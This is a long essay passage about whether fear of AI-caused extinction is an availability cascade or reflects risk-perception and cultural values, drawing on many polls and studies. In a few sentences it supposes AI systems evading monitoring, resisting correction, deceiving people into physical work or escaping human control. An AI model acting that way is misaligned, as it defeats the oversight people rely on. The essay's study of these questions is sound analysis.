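| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Same | 36% |
| October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

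The last three rows show how much the results depend on the question and the sample. Someone could report a collapse or a surge in fear just by choosing which two polls to compare.

The first three rows are more useful because the wording stayed the same. AI systems improved a great deal in 2024, yet fewer people were worried at the end of that year than in 2023. Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's review of the year, says "AI panic" had led to a backlash. If so, the public was reacting more to what people said about AI than to what it could do, as the claim about spread requires. The fall is too large to be chance if all three polls chose their samples in the same way, but three polls are limited evidence. The trend later reversed, and YouGov found more people worried about extinction than in March 2025.

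The news and the technology usually change together, so timing is a poor test for a cascade. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. ChatGPT attracted wide public interest that year, and leading researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People may have been reacting to the chatbot, the statement or both.

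A difference between political groups gives a better clue. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among American liberals, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the advances alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The groups must have heard different things, trusted different people, or drawn different conclusions from the same news. Any of these would fit Kahan and Braman's idea that beliefs about danger spread within groups of like-minded people.

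Coxon's resignation did not create the fear that AI will destroy humanity, because a majority in the Yahoo survey already thought that likely 11 months earlier. The resignation still looks like the start of a cascade, since news outlets around the world reported the warnings within days. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll taken about ten days later. But Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives (53 per cent). That question was not about extinction, so it could have missed a change in people's fear of it.

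People also have more firsthand evidence about AI than Love Canal residents had about the air in their basements. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can learn from using chatbots what AI can do, but not whether anyone could control a much more capable system. In the late-2024 poll, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. This does not fit the idea that fear comes mainly from ignorance, but people who feel well informed may be more worried because they have read more warnings.

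### Belief without urgency

Love Canal's residents demonstrated and took hostages. Most people who expect AI to wipe out humanity do much less. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but 25 per cent thought so without naming AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both:

- Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 2 / 27 ≈ 7 per cent put AI in their top two issues.
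- Among all voters, 6 per cent did.

People who expected AI to end humanity were thus about as likely as others to treat it as a political priority. Many of them may have been repeating something they had heard and only half believed. Or they may have been convinced but thought politicians could do nothing, or they may have cared more about this month's rent.

Campaigners have noticed the same problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have "not produced sustained mobilization". They attribute this partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and underestimating exponential growth. If they are right, fear of extinction is so far a weak cascade at most. They are also would-be availability entrepreneurs, openly looking for a message that will spread better.

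### What happens when people read a warning?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect of such messages in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Their study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it already causes, such as biased decisions, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Hoes says in SciTechDaily's report of the study that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* stresses that people were still more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

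In the experiments, reading that AI may be catastrophic made participants more afraid of catastrophe, which is one step of a cascade. But an accurate warning would also raise fear. Participants also read the headlines alone, so the results can't show whether frightened people go on to frighten others.

In a closer test, researchers would tell participants how many earlier participants were worried, then ask for their own opinion. They would repeat this with many separate groups. If some groups settled on alarm and others on calm, depending on the first few answers, that would be strong evidence that people were copying one another.

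Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from real harms. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that it does, much as Kuran and Sunstein thought Love Canal distracted Americans from diet and exercise. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in what people worried about, although legislators may be easier to distract because they have limited time.

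### Who is campaigning, and who keeps quiet?

Andreessen's a16z essay divides those who call for AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that benefited from Prohibition. He says professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". According to Techdirt, the Future of Life Institute partly funded Tristan Harris, a campaigner who warned the public about extinction.

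People paid to study a danger do have a reason to find one, but Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which gives him a reason to dismiss the danger. In his essay on cascades, he calls startup founders availability entrepreneurs because they try to get everyone talking about their product. The heads of AI companies have promised to cure all diseases and bring about an "age of abundance", and such promises can spread as easily as warnings.

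Luccioni and LaCroix accept that there is a moral panic but blame AI companies for it. In their view, a company that warns that its technology could destroy civilisation is also advertising how powerful the technology is. The economist Robert Shiller makes a similar point about jobs, according to Roytburg's *Nobel laureate economist warns* (2026). This commercial motive might explain some of what chief executives say, but it doesn't explain well why Coxon gave up his job and told the public that his former employers were behaving irresponsibly. A company could also profit from an accurate warning, so its motive doesn't settle whether the warning is true.

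A reputational cascade also depends on people hiding their doubts, and people on both sides of the AI debate face pressure to do so. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called those who predict disaster "apocalyptic cults", The Decoder reported, and Andreessen also calls them a cult. A young researcher who worries about extinction might keep quiet to avoid that label. But students have also booed graduation speakers who mentioned AI, so a graduate who likes the technology might keep quiet too.

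Nobody seems to have measured how many people hide their worries about AI, or their doubts about those worries. But Hubinger voiced his fears while still working at Anthropic, and LeCun and Cantrill have dismissed such fears just as publicly. So if there is a reputational cascade among experts, it has not silenced either side.

### Could expert alarm be a cascade?

Most people have to rely on experts to judge the danger of losing control of AI. But experts listen to one another too, and the public can easily misread what they agree on. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes interviews with experts who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. A few shared its focus on extinction, but many, such as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, were much more concerned with present problems. Anyone who read each signature as a prediction of possible extinction made a similar mistake to D in Kuran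 and Sunstein's story, who took C's polite agreement as evidence. Unlike C, the signatories were sincere, but many had other reasons for wanting a pause.

Surveys that researchers answer in private avoid some of this confusion. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent. Another group of researchers was asked a narrower question, how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, still used the 2023 results as its benchmark for expert estimates.

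The two estimates are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be more likely from one particular cause than from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the answers clearly depend on the wording. They are also three years old, but they do show that serious concern about extinction was common among AI researchers well before Coxon resigned, and that the typical researcher still thought extinction unlikely.

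How much evidence do thousands of opinions provide? It depends on how far the experts share the same errors. If *n* experts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 2,778 experts and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10. Researchers who read the same papers and go to the same conferences could easily have more closely correlated errors. Cantrill is therefore right that the number of frightened experts is weak evidence in itself, but so is the number of calm ones.

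What each expert knows independently matters more. Hubinger studies how AI systems go wrong, so he has evidence that most of the public lacks. But an outsider can't tell how much of his estimate comes from experiments and how much from working among people who share his fears. Publishing the experiments would help outsiders judge the estimate more than another signature on a letter would.

Some experts have looked at much of the same technology and reached a different conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but reject treating it as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They disagree with Hubinger partly about what future systems will be like, and more data on present systems may not settle that disagreement.

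### How could anyone show that the fear is mistaken?

Researchers could eventually check the fears about Love Canal against measurements of exposure and records of illness, and some fears about AI can be checked in a similar way. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) criticises commentators for using news of cyberattacks to make people more afraid of AI. One of his examples is a post about AI agents "hitting" American banks, which cited a report that more agents were accessing bank accounts. Each agent might belong to a thief or to the customer, and the bank can find out which.

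Job losses are also measurable, at least after they happen. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs for people, up from 56 per cent a year earlier. Yet the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations most exposed to AI since late 2022. This gap gives some support to the idea that talk is causing the fear. But most people were making a prediction, which can be right even if the statistics don't show a change yet.

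Andreessen thinks history refutes the prediction. New machines have repeatedly made goods cheaper, which left people with more money to spend on other things and so created new jobs. People feared mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, but by late 2019 there were more jobs than ever, at higher wages. This track record is real, but it is a good guide to AI only if people can still do the new jobs better or more cheaply than machines can. If an AI system did a job as well as a person for $5 an hour, no employer would have a commercial reason to pay the person $20.

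Shiller adds that if millions of people expect to lose their jobs and cut their spending, businesses may lay off workers, and the fear will have helped cause the job losses people expected. In that case, statistics showing lost jobs would not prove that the people who first raised the alarm had been right about AI.

A prediction of extinction is much harder to check. Andreessen asks what would falsify it, and complains that the answer he mostly hears is "You can't prove it won't happen!" His question is a fair challenge to anyone who gives a precise probability, but his own claim that AI will not kill everyone is equally hard to test in advance.

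Researchers can test parts of the argument by checking whether present systems evade monitoring or resist correction, and outside reviewers can inspect a laboratory's safeguards. These checks are the nearest equivalent to the air samples at Love Canal. Bad results would be a reason for more concern, while good results would be reassuring about today's systems but much less so about more capable ones.

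In the meantime, sceptics rely on general arguments. Andreessen says that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals and will not come alive. But a system could carry out a harmful plan without being alive or wanting anything, just as a chess program beats its opponents without wanting to. Cantrill's argument is better. He points out that acting in the world takes physical work as well as intelligence, that robots can't yet do most of that work, and that AI has only the physical powers people give it. Someone who fears extinction could answer that people are already giving it more of those powers, and that a system could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it. Cantrill is right, though, that Coxon named biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure without explaining how either would kill everyone.

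CSIS cites failed predictions, such as 1960s forecasts of mass famine, which are some evidence that experts exaggerate. But a list of failures leaves out warnings that were right, such as those about smoking. And no record of past predictions could include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it.

Even if every earlier alarm had been false, that would not prove that the one about AI is false too. By a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after 20 false alarms and no true ones, the chance that the next is true is (0 + 1) / (20 + 2), or about 1 in 22. This is not a serious estimate, because it assumes that AI is just like the earlier cases and that nobody knows anything else about it. But it shows that 20 false alarms are too few to rule out a danger this large.

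Sunstein has described AI as a possible example of a danger whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. He thinks strong precautions can be reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also warns that avoiding every worst case would mean giving up enormous benefits. So Sunstein, who did more than any other scholar to explain harmful cascades, does not treat fear of an AI catastrophe as an obvious example of one.

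### Could reassurance be a cascade?

An informational cascade can spread false calm as easily as false alarm. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of speakers' arguments about AI risk, two speakers said that fiction and culture have conditioned people to fear AI, while six said that complacency and denial are delaying work on safety. These numbers don't show which side is right, but they show that people can explain away calm as readily as fear. Davies and Roy-Stang likewise warn that errors of judgement can undermine efforts to make AI safe.

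Andreessen recommends Pessimists Archive, a collection of past scares about new technology. A reader who has just seen dozens of foolish warnings about bicycles and radio will find it easy to think of false alarms, and may overestimate how often alarms are false. Nobody has yet seen an AI system escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, so the only vivid examples of one are in films, which people know are invented.

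Investors may be especially prone to this kind of cascade. A fund manager who sees rivals putting billions of dollars into AI might assume they have looked into the risk of losing control of it, when they are assuming the same about her.

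## Do dread, fairness, control and cultural values explain concern about AI?

A fear can spread through a cascade and still express something people care about. If Slovic is right, people should object to AI most where its risks seem imposed on them, unfairly shared or beyond their control. If Kahan is right, people with different cultural worldviews should disagree about how dangerous AI is. Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of people about AI, but few have asked questions that would test either prediction.

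### Studies that borrow Slovic's method

Several studies of AI cite Slovic's surveys but leave out the qualities that his group asked people to rate.

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany. Each person saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, ranging from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

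The average ratings of risk and benefit together explained 96 per cent of the variation in overall value between statements. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 230 people rated each statement and averaging removed most of the differences between individuals. Also, almost by definition, people will call an idea positive if they find it useful and safe. Likelihood had no significant relation to value, but this is not probability neglect, since someone can sensibly think an outcome both terrible and unlikely.

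*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a much smaller study, compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China, chosen because they were easy to reach. The table shows its results beside those of the larger German survey. A weight of −0.5 means that when perceived risk is one standard deviation higher and benefit is the same, overall value is half a standard deviation lower.

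| Sample | People | Weight of risk | Weight of benefit | Variation in value explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, representative | 1,100 | −0.504 | 0.710 | 96% |
| Germany, easily reached | 52 | −0.337 | 0.715 | 84% |
| China, easily reached | 60 | −0.463 | 0.484 | 63% |

The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society, but they gave risk more weight than the 52 Germans did. The representative German sample gave risk more weight than either group, so the difference between the two small groups may have more to do with who took part than with German or Chinese culture.

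In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the same team (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) put 71 scenarios to 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups had similar views of AI diagnosing illness and of criminals using AI. They differed more over AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

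Slovic would expect the public to object to AI in legal and political decisions because these involve power over other people. But someone who dislikes AI judges may just expect them to make more mistakes, and ratings of risk and benefit don't show which reason a person has.

None of these three studies measured dread, control or fairness. Their measures bear more on the affect heuristic, which Sunstein used against Slovic. If participants simply liked some of the ideas and disliked others, their ratings of risk, benefit and value would also be closely related.

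### Four kinds of worrier, or one scale of worry?

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, an American study by Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), cites both Slovic and the cultural theory of Douglas and Wildavsky. The researchers analysed 5,255 adults' answers to a Pew Research Center survey in August 2024. Six of the nine questions they used asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and loss of jobs. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation went far enough.

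Rafe and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. It produced four:

- **"Extreme Alarm" (29 per cent):** extremely concerned about nearly everything.
- **"Concerned Pragmatists" (43 per cent):** mostly very concerned.
- **"Moderate Skeptics" (18 per cent):** mostly somewhat concerned.
- **"AI Ambivalent" (11 per cent):** less concerned and more trusting, with widely scattered answers.

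Rafe and colleagues regard these groups as different kinds of people, but the first three seem to differ mainly in how worried they are. The researchers also chose the number of groups partly by judgement, because the statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried.

People in the most alarmed group also thought that speeding, drunk driving and using a phone while driving were worse problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence for cultural theory, which they interpret as predicting that people who worry about one danger will also worry about others. That is doubtful, because the best evidence in Kahan's 2004 survey that culture shapes fear was that people's fears were selective. Someone who worries more about everything may just be anxious, or may tend to tick the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

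The question about biased decisions concerns one kind of unfairness. But the analysis included no measure of dread, control or whether the people who bear AI's risks also get its benefits, and no worldview scales. None of the nine questions was about extinction, so even "Extreme Alarm" means alarm about more ordinary harms.

### What do people fear from AI?

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among young adults. TechSpot's *Pew survey* puts the share at 52 per cent. Young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026).

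These overall figures combine several fears, and Slovic's objection suits some of them better than others.

**Jobs.** Fairness is relevant to job loss because the owners of an AI system may profit while the workers it replaces lose their income. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about economic inequality as well as jobs in a 37-country survey. But someone who tells a pollster that AI will take their job may be predicting job loss rather than complaining about unfairness.

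People can agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether to worry. *Why They Disagree* describes two podcast guests, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the change will make society richer and is no cause for concern, while Dalio considers it an emergency that needs a serious plan. Evidence could settle their disagreement about whether the gains will spread without help, but not their disagreement about what a society that gains on average owes to those who lose.

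When a fraudster misuses AI to clone someone's voice, the victim has not chosen the risk and gets nothing in return. In Rafe and colleagues' most alarmed group, people had a 94 per cent chance of saying they were extremely concerned about impersonation, compared with 74 per cent for job losses. This fits Slovic's idea of an imposed risk, but the availability heuristic would also explain it, because many people have had a scam call or heard about a friend's.

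Slovic's argument should be strongest on children's safety, since a child can't weigh up the risks of relying on a chatbot for companionship. This is an inference from cases like Alar, not a finding about AI.

**Loss of control.** *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults want the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. In the same AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half thought it highly important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said that about competing with China.

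### Whose control?

The demand for human control of AI does not prove Slovic right, because "control" has more than one meaning. In his surveys, a risk was controllable if the people exposed to it could avoid harm by skill or care. A person who wants AI under human control may only mean that somebody should be able to switch it off. An AI system that perfectly obeyed a company's executives would be under human control, but a worker it replaced would have no more say over it than if it obeyed nobody.

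Some people seem to want control in Slovic's sense. Brauner and colleagues describe a British study by Cave and others in which participants felt powerless over the development of AI and thought that governments and companies were driving it. But a person may want humans in charge only because she expects an uncontrolled system to kill people. In that case, she might drop her demand if she came to believe that the danger was negligible.

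A poll about healthcare is slightly better at separating the wish for control from expectations about results. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, but 60 per cent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. They were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative tasks, but wanted a human to review its work.

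People's discomfort may come from expecting harms other than worse health, since about half also thought AI would damage patients' relationships with doctors and the security of their records. If they cared only about getting well, one might expect their comfort to be as evenly split as their expectations about health.

The differences between tasks are more suggestive. People were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims. A bad translation can hurt a patient as much as a rejected claim can, but an insurer saves money by rejecting a claim, and the patient may be unable to challenge a decision that no person made. Fairness and trust, the factors that interest Slovic, explain this ranking better than fear of technology does, although Pew did not ask people for their reasons.

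Americans also have little confidence in the politicians who would have to control AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that few people think either party would handle it better and that 67 per cent disapprove of President Donald Trump's performance on the issue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The word "independent" may have attracted people who distrust both the companies and the government. Slovic's work on trust suggests that such people will be hard to reassure.

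### A direct test of the worldview scales

Kahan's theory has had a more direct test than Slovic's. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2022). They adapted Kahan's questions to measure individualism and egalitarianism, and added scales for general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. They then compared a statistical model that included these four values with one that removed their direct effects on opinions about AI. Both models included characteristics such as age, sex, education and political orientation.

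| Opinion about AI | Variation explained without the four values | With them |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| It should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
| Government should regulate it | 8% | 20% |
| Support for its use | 46% | 47% |

The last row hardly changes because both versions also used people's expectations of benefit, which predict support for AI very well.

The other increases are larger than the 6 percentage points that worldviews added for environmental risk in Kahan's survey. But only individualism and egalitarianism come from cultural theory. The scale for scepticism about technology included the statement that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable", so it partly measures worry about technology, as Dake's scale for equality did. The table can't show how much individualism and egalitarianism explain by themselves.

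Individualists tended to support AI, as they tend to support other technologies. But egalitarians also tended to support it, although in earlier research they were more worried than others about nuclear power and pollution. They were more favourable than others even to AI weapons.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. That is possible, but if egalitarians had opposed AI, it would have been just as easy to explain their opposition by saying that AI makes rich companies more powerful. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release, when most people had little experience of AI, so egalitarians may have changed their minds since.

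Another result fits Slovic's view better. People who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more likely to support its use, but this expectation made much less difference to whether they wanted AI managed or regulated. Wanting this oversight therefore doesn't seem to depend mainly on thinking AI will do more harm than good.

### Values in 24 countries

A much larger survey casts doubt on the idea that broad values sort people into supporters and opponents of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used early data from the latest World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries about subjects such as religion, authority, sexual morality, immigration and redistribution. The survey also asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, and 57 per cent of those who gave a clear answer said good.

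Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using the answers about AI. The share of each group who called AI good ranged only from 49 per cent, among a group of religious traditionalists, to 62 per cent, among secular people who strongly favoured private choice. A more cosmopolitan secular group, concentrated partly in Canada and Sweden, was below average at 54 per cent. A religious group with restrictive views on personal morality was near the top at 60 per cent.

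The group a person belonged to explained 0.7 per cent of the variation in opinion, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. That is far too weak to suggest that people with different values form opposing camps.

The groups were not based on Kahan's scales, and combining 24 countries may hide divisions that exist in only some of them. A person can also think AI is good for humanity and still fear one of its dangers. Even so, if AI everywhere had the cultural meaning that guns have in the United States, the differences should have been much larger.

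The belief that science and technology make the world better was by far the best predictor. It was among the ten strongest predictors in every country in at least some versions of the analysis. In a group of ten mostly secular countries that included the United States and Japan, people who were one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good.

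Optimism about science is partly a value and partly a belief about what science has achieved, so it does not fit neatly into either Sunstein's account or his critics'. It may lead some people to underestimate AI's dangers, as pessimism may lead others to exaggerate them.

Trust did not have a simple effect either. In several groups, people who were confident that institutions are competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably. But once the analysis controlled for other factors, people who had more confidence in their government than their compatriots did were sometimes less favourable. Flanders and Nungsari cite research by Molina and Sundar in which people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more. For example, a citizen who thinks local judges are corrupt might welcome an AI judge for that reason.

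### Are Americans dividing by party?

Kahan's theory is about worldviews, not parties, but a danger that divides people by worldview will often divide Democrats from Republicans too. The parties seem to have divided over AI only recently.

Rafe and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 2,700 Americans by Bao and others, who found that attitudes to AI were not openly political. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were somewhat less supportive of AI than liberals, but also less keen on government regulation of it.

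The Pew data from August 2024 show how small the division still was. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds that Democrats had of being in the most alarmed group instead of the largest one. But each step from liberal towards conservative on a five-point scale multiplied those odds by 0.9. A conservative is two steps from a liberal, so for a conservative Republican compared with a liberal Democrat, the combined effect is:

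1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.97

The two were therefore almost equally likely to be extremely alarmed if they were otherwise alike. Age, sex, race, income, party and ideology together poorly predicted which group a person belonged to.

By September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats told YouGov that the risks of AI were "very serious", compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. Pew had asked a different question, so the two surveys do not prove that a gap opened. But YouGov also asked repeatedly about extinction, and liberals became much more worried after 2023 while conservatives did not, which suggests that a gap did open.

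This gives Kahan some support, but people's views on equality and individual freedom usually change slowly, so those views alone cannot explain a gap that appeared within about two years. Politicians' messages to Americans have changed faster. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Republicans who trust him may have become less worried, and Democrats who dislike him may have become more worried. Such a shift would fit Kahan's account, but it would also fit a separate cascade within each party.

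Democrats and Republicans still agree on a lot. Ortutay and Sanders describe concern over the speed of AI development as bipartisan, and most people in both parties think protecting workers is important. These results are compatible with YouGov's if members of both parties want safeguards but Democrats feel more urgency.

Kahan's objection explains less where the parties agree. If Democrats and Republicans worry about losing control of AI for the same reasons, their different worldviews can't be the cause. Their fear could then be a reasonable response to evidence, or it could reflect values or a mistake that nearly all Americans share. All these polls predate the congressional elections of November 2026, and no later poll appears to have compared the parties on AI.

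### Do values also affect people who dismiss the danger?

Cultural cognition can also make people too calm, since an individualist who dislikes regulation has a motive to believe that AI is safe.

Experts have motives too. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course on AI, most of whom had worked in technology. On a five-point scale, the students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. The gap was 1.29 points for self-driving cars. One would expect such gaps if people who hope to earn a living from AI persuade themselves that it is good.

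However, the students were slightly less positive than the public about systems that recommend news and products, which are also very profitable. Four fifths of the students were men, and they had higher incomes and less general distrust of technology than the public, all of which were associated with support for AI. Their enthusiasm may therefore come from the same kinds of background and values that shape public opinion, rather than from professional self-interest.

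Or the students may know more. An engineer who has tested a self-driving car has evidence that most people lack, and her background doesn't make that evidence worthless. But we can learn little about extinction from the students' confidence in particular products. A researcher can, without contradiction, expect self-driving cars to save lives and fear that a far more capable system will one day escape human control.

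### Values or the news?

Media influence could explain even a strong correlation between values and fear. Suppose an alarming story about AI has the same effect on everyone who reads it, but liberals see twice as many such stories as conservatives. A survey would find liberals more worried, even though their values had not affected how they judged any of the stories. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people with different values the same information, as Kahan did with nanotechnology.

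People's estimates of the existential risk from AI can change in one evening. Most of the evidence so far, apart from *Why They Disagree*, comes from people answering a survey once, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk rose by 6 percentage points, and by 12 among the 15 who had known a little about the subject. Their views on equality or individual freedom are unlikely to have changed that evening, so what they heard must have made the difference. But 54 of the 89 gave the same answer afterwards, and people who attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument.

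Before the talk, how much people knew about the subject had no clear relation to how worried they were. Afterwards, those who had known less were more worried. This change in opinion does not show whether they learned something the others had already taken into account or were easier to persuade.

The media can also spread enthusiasm. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in China by Cui and Wu, which found that people's media use was linked to how beneficial they thought AI was, but not to how risky they thought it was. Brauner and colleagues suggest this may be because the government controls the media and portrays AI favourably. If so, differences in news coverage could explain part of the apparent cultural difference between China and Germany.

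### Do optimists and pessimists want different things?

If disagreement about AI came mainly from values, people who debate it should disagree about what is desirable. *Why They Disagree* tested this with almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent researchers and executives have discussed AI. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into separate claims, including some the guest had left unstated. It then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled.

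In arguments about extinction, 40 per cent of root disagreements concerned causes, such as whether safety measures would work, 26 per cent concerned forecasts, and 11 per cent concerned values. In arguments about jobs, forecasts made up 48 per cent and values 7 per cent. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of all disagreements. Some guests, for example, did not dispute that a chatbot could make people feel less lonely, but denied that this was as good as human company.

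Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system and that there would be no second chance.

This counts against the simplest version of the value account, at least for the experts and other guests on one podcast. LeCun is calmer than Yampolskiy, but apparently not because he minds extinction less. This is weaker evidence against Kahan, who thinks values influence people partly by changing their beliefs about causes. If LeCun's outlook made him more willing to believe in countermeasures, the method would record only a disagreement about causes, not the value behind it. Members of the public who say they fear extinction may also have different reasons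 from the experts.

Whatever the reason for their disagreement, neither dread nor worldview can settle which of them is right, and the answer matters enormously. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from extinction would be:

- If the chance is one in a million: 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000.
- If the chance is 10 per cent: 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million.

A citizen who gives imposed deaths triple weight, like the one in the chemical plant example, would triple both totals, but moving from the lower estimate to the higher one multiplies the total by 100,000. Her objection to imposed risk justifies wanting more protection under either estimate, but it doesn't give her a reason to think the higher one is correct.
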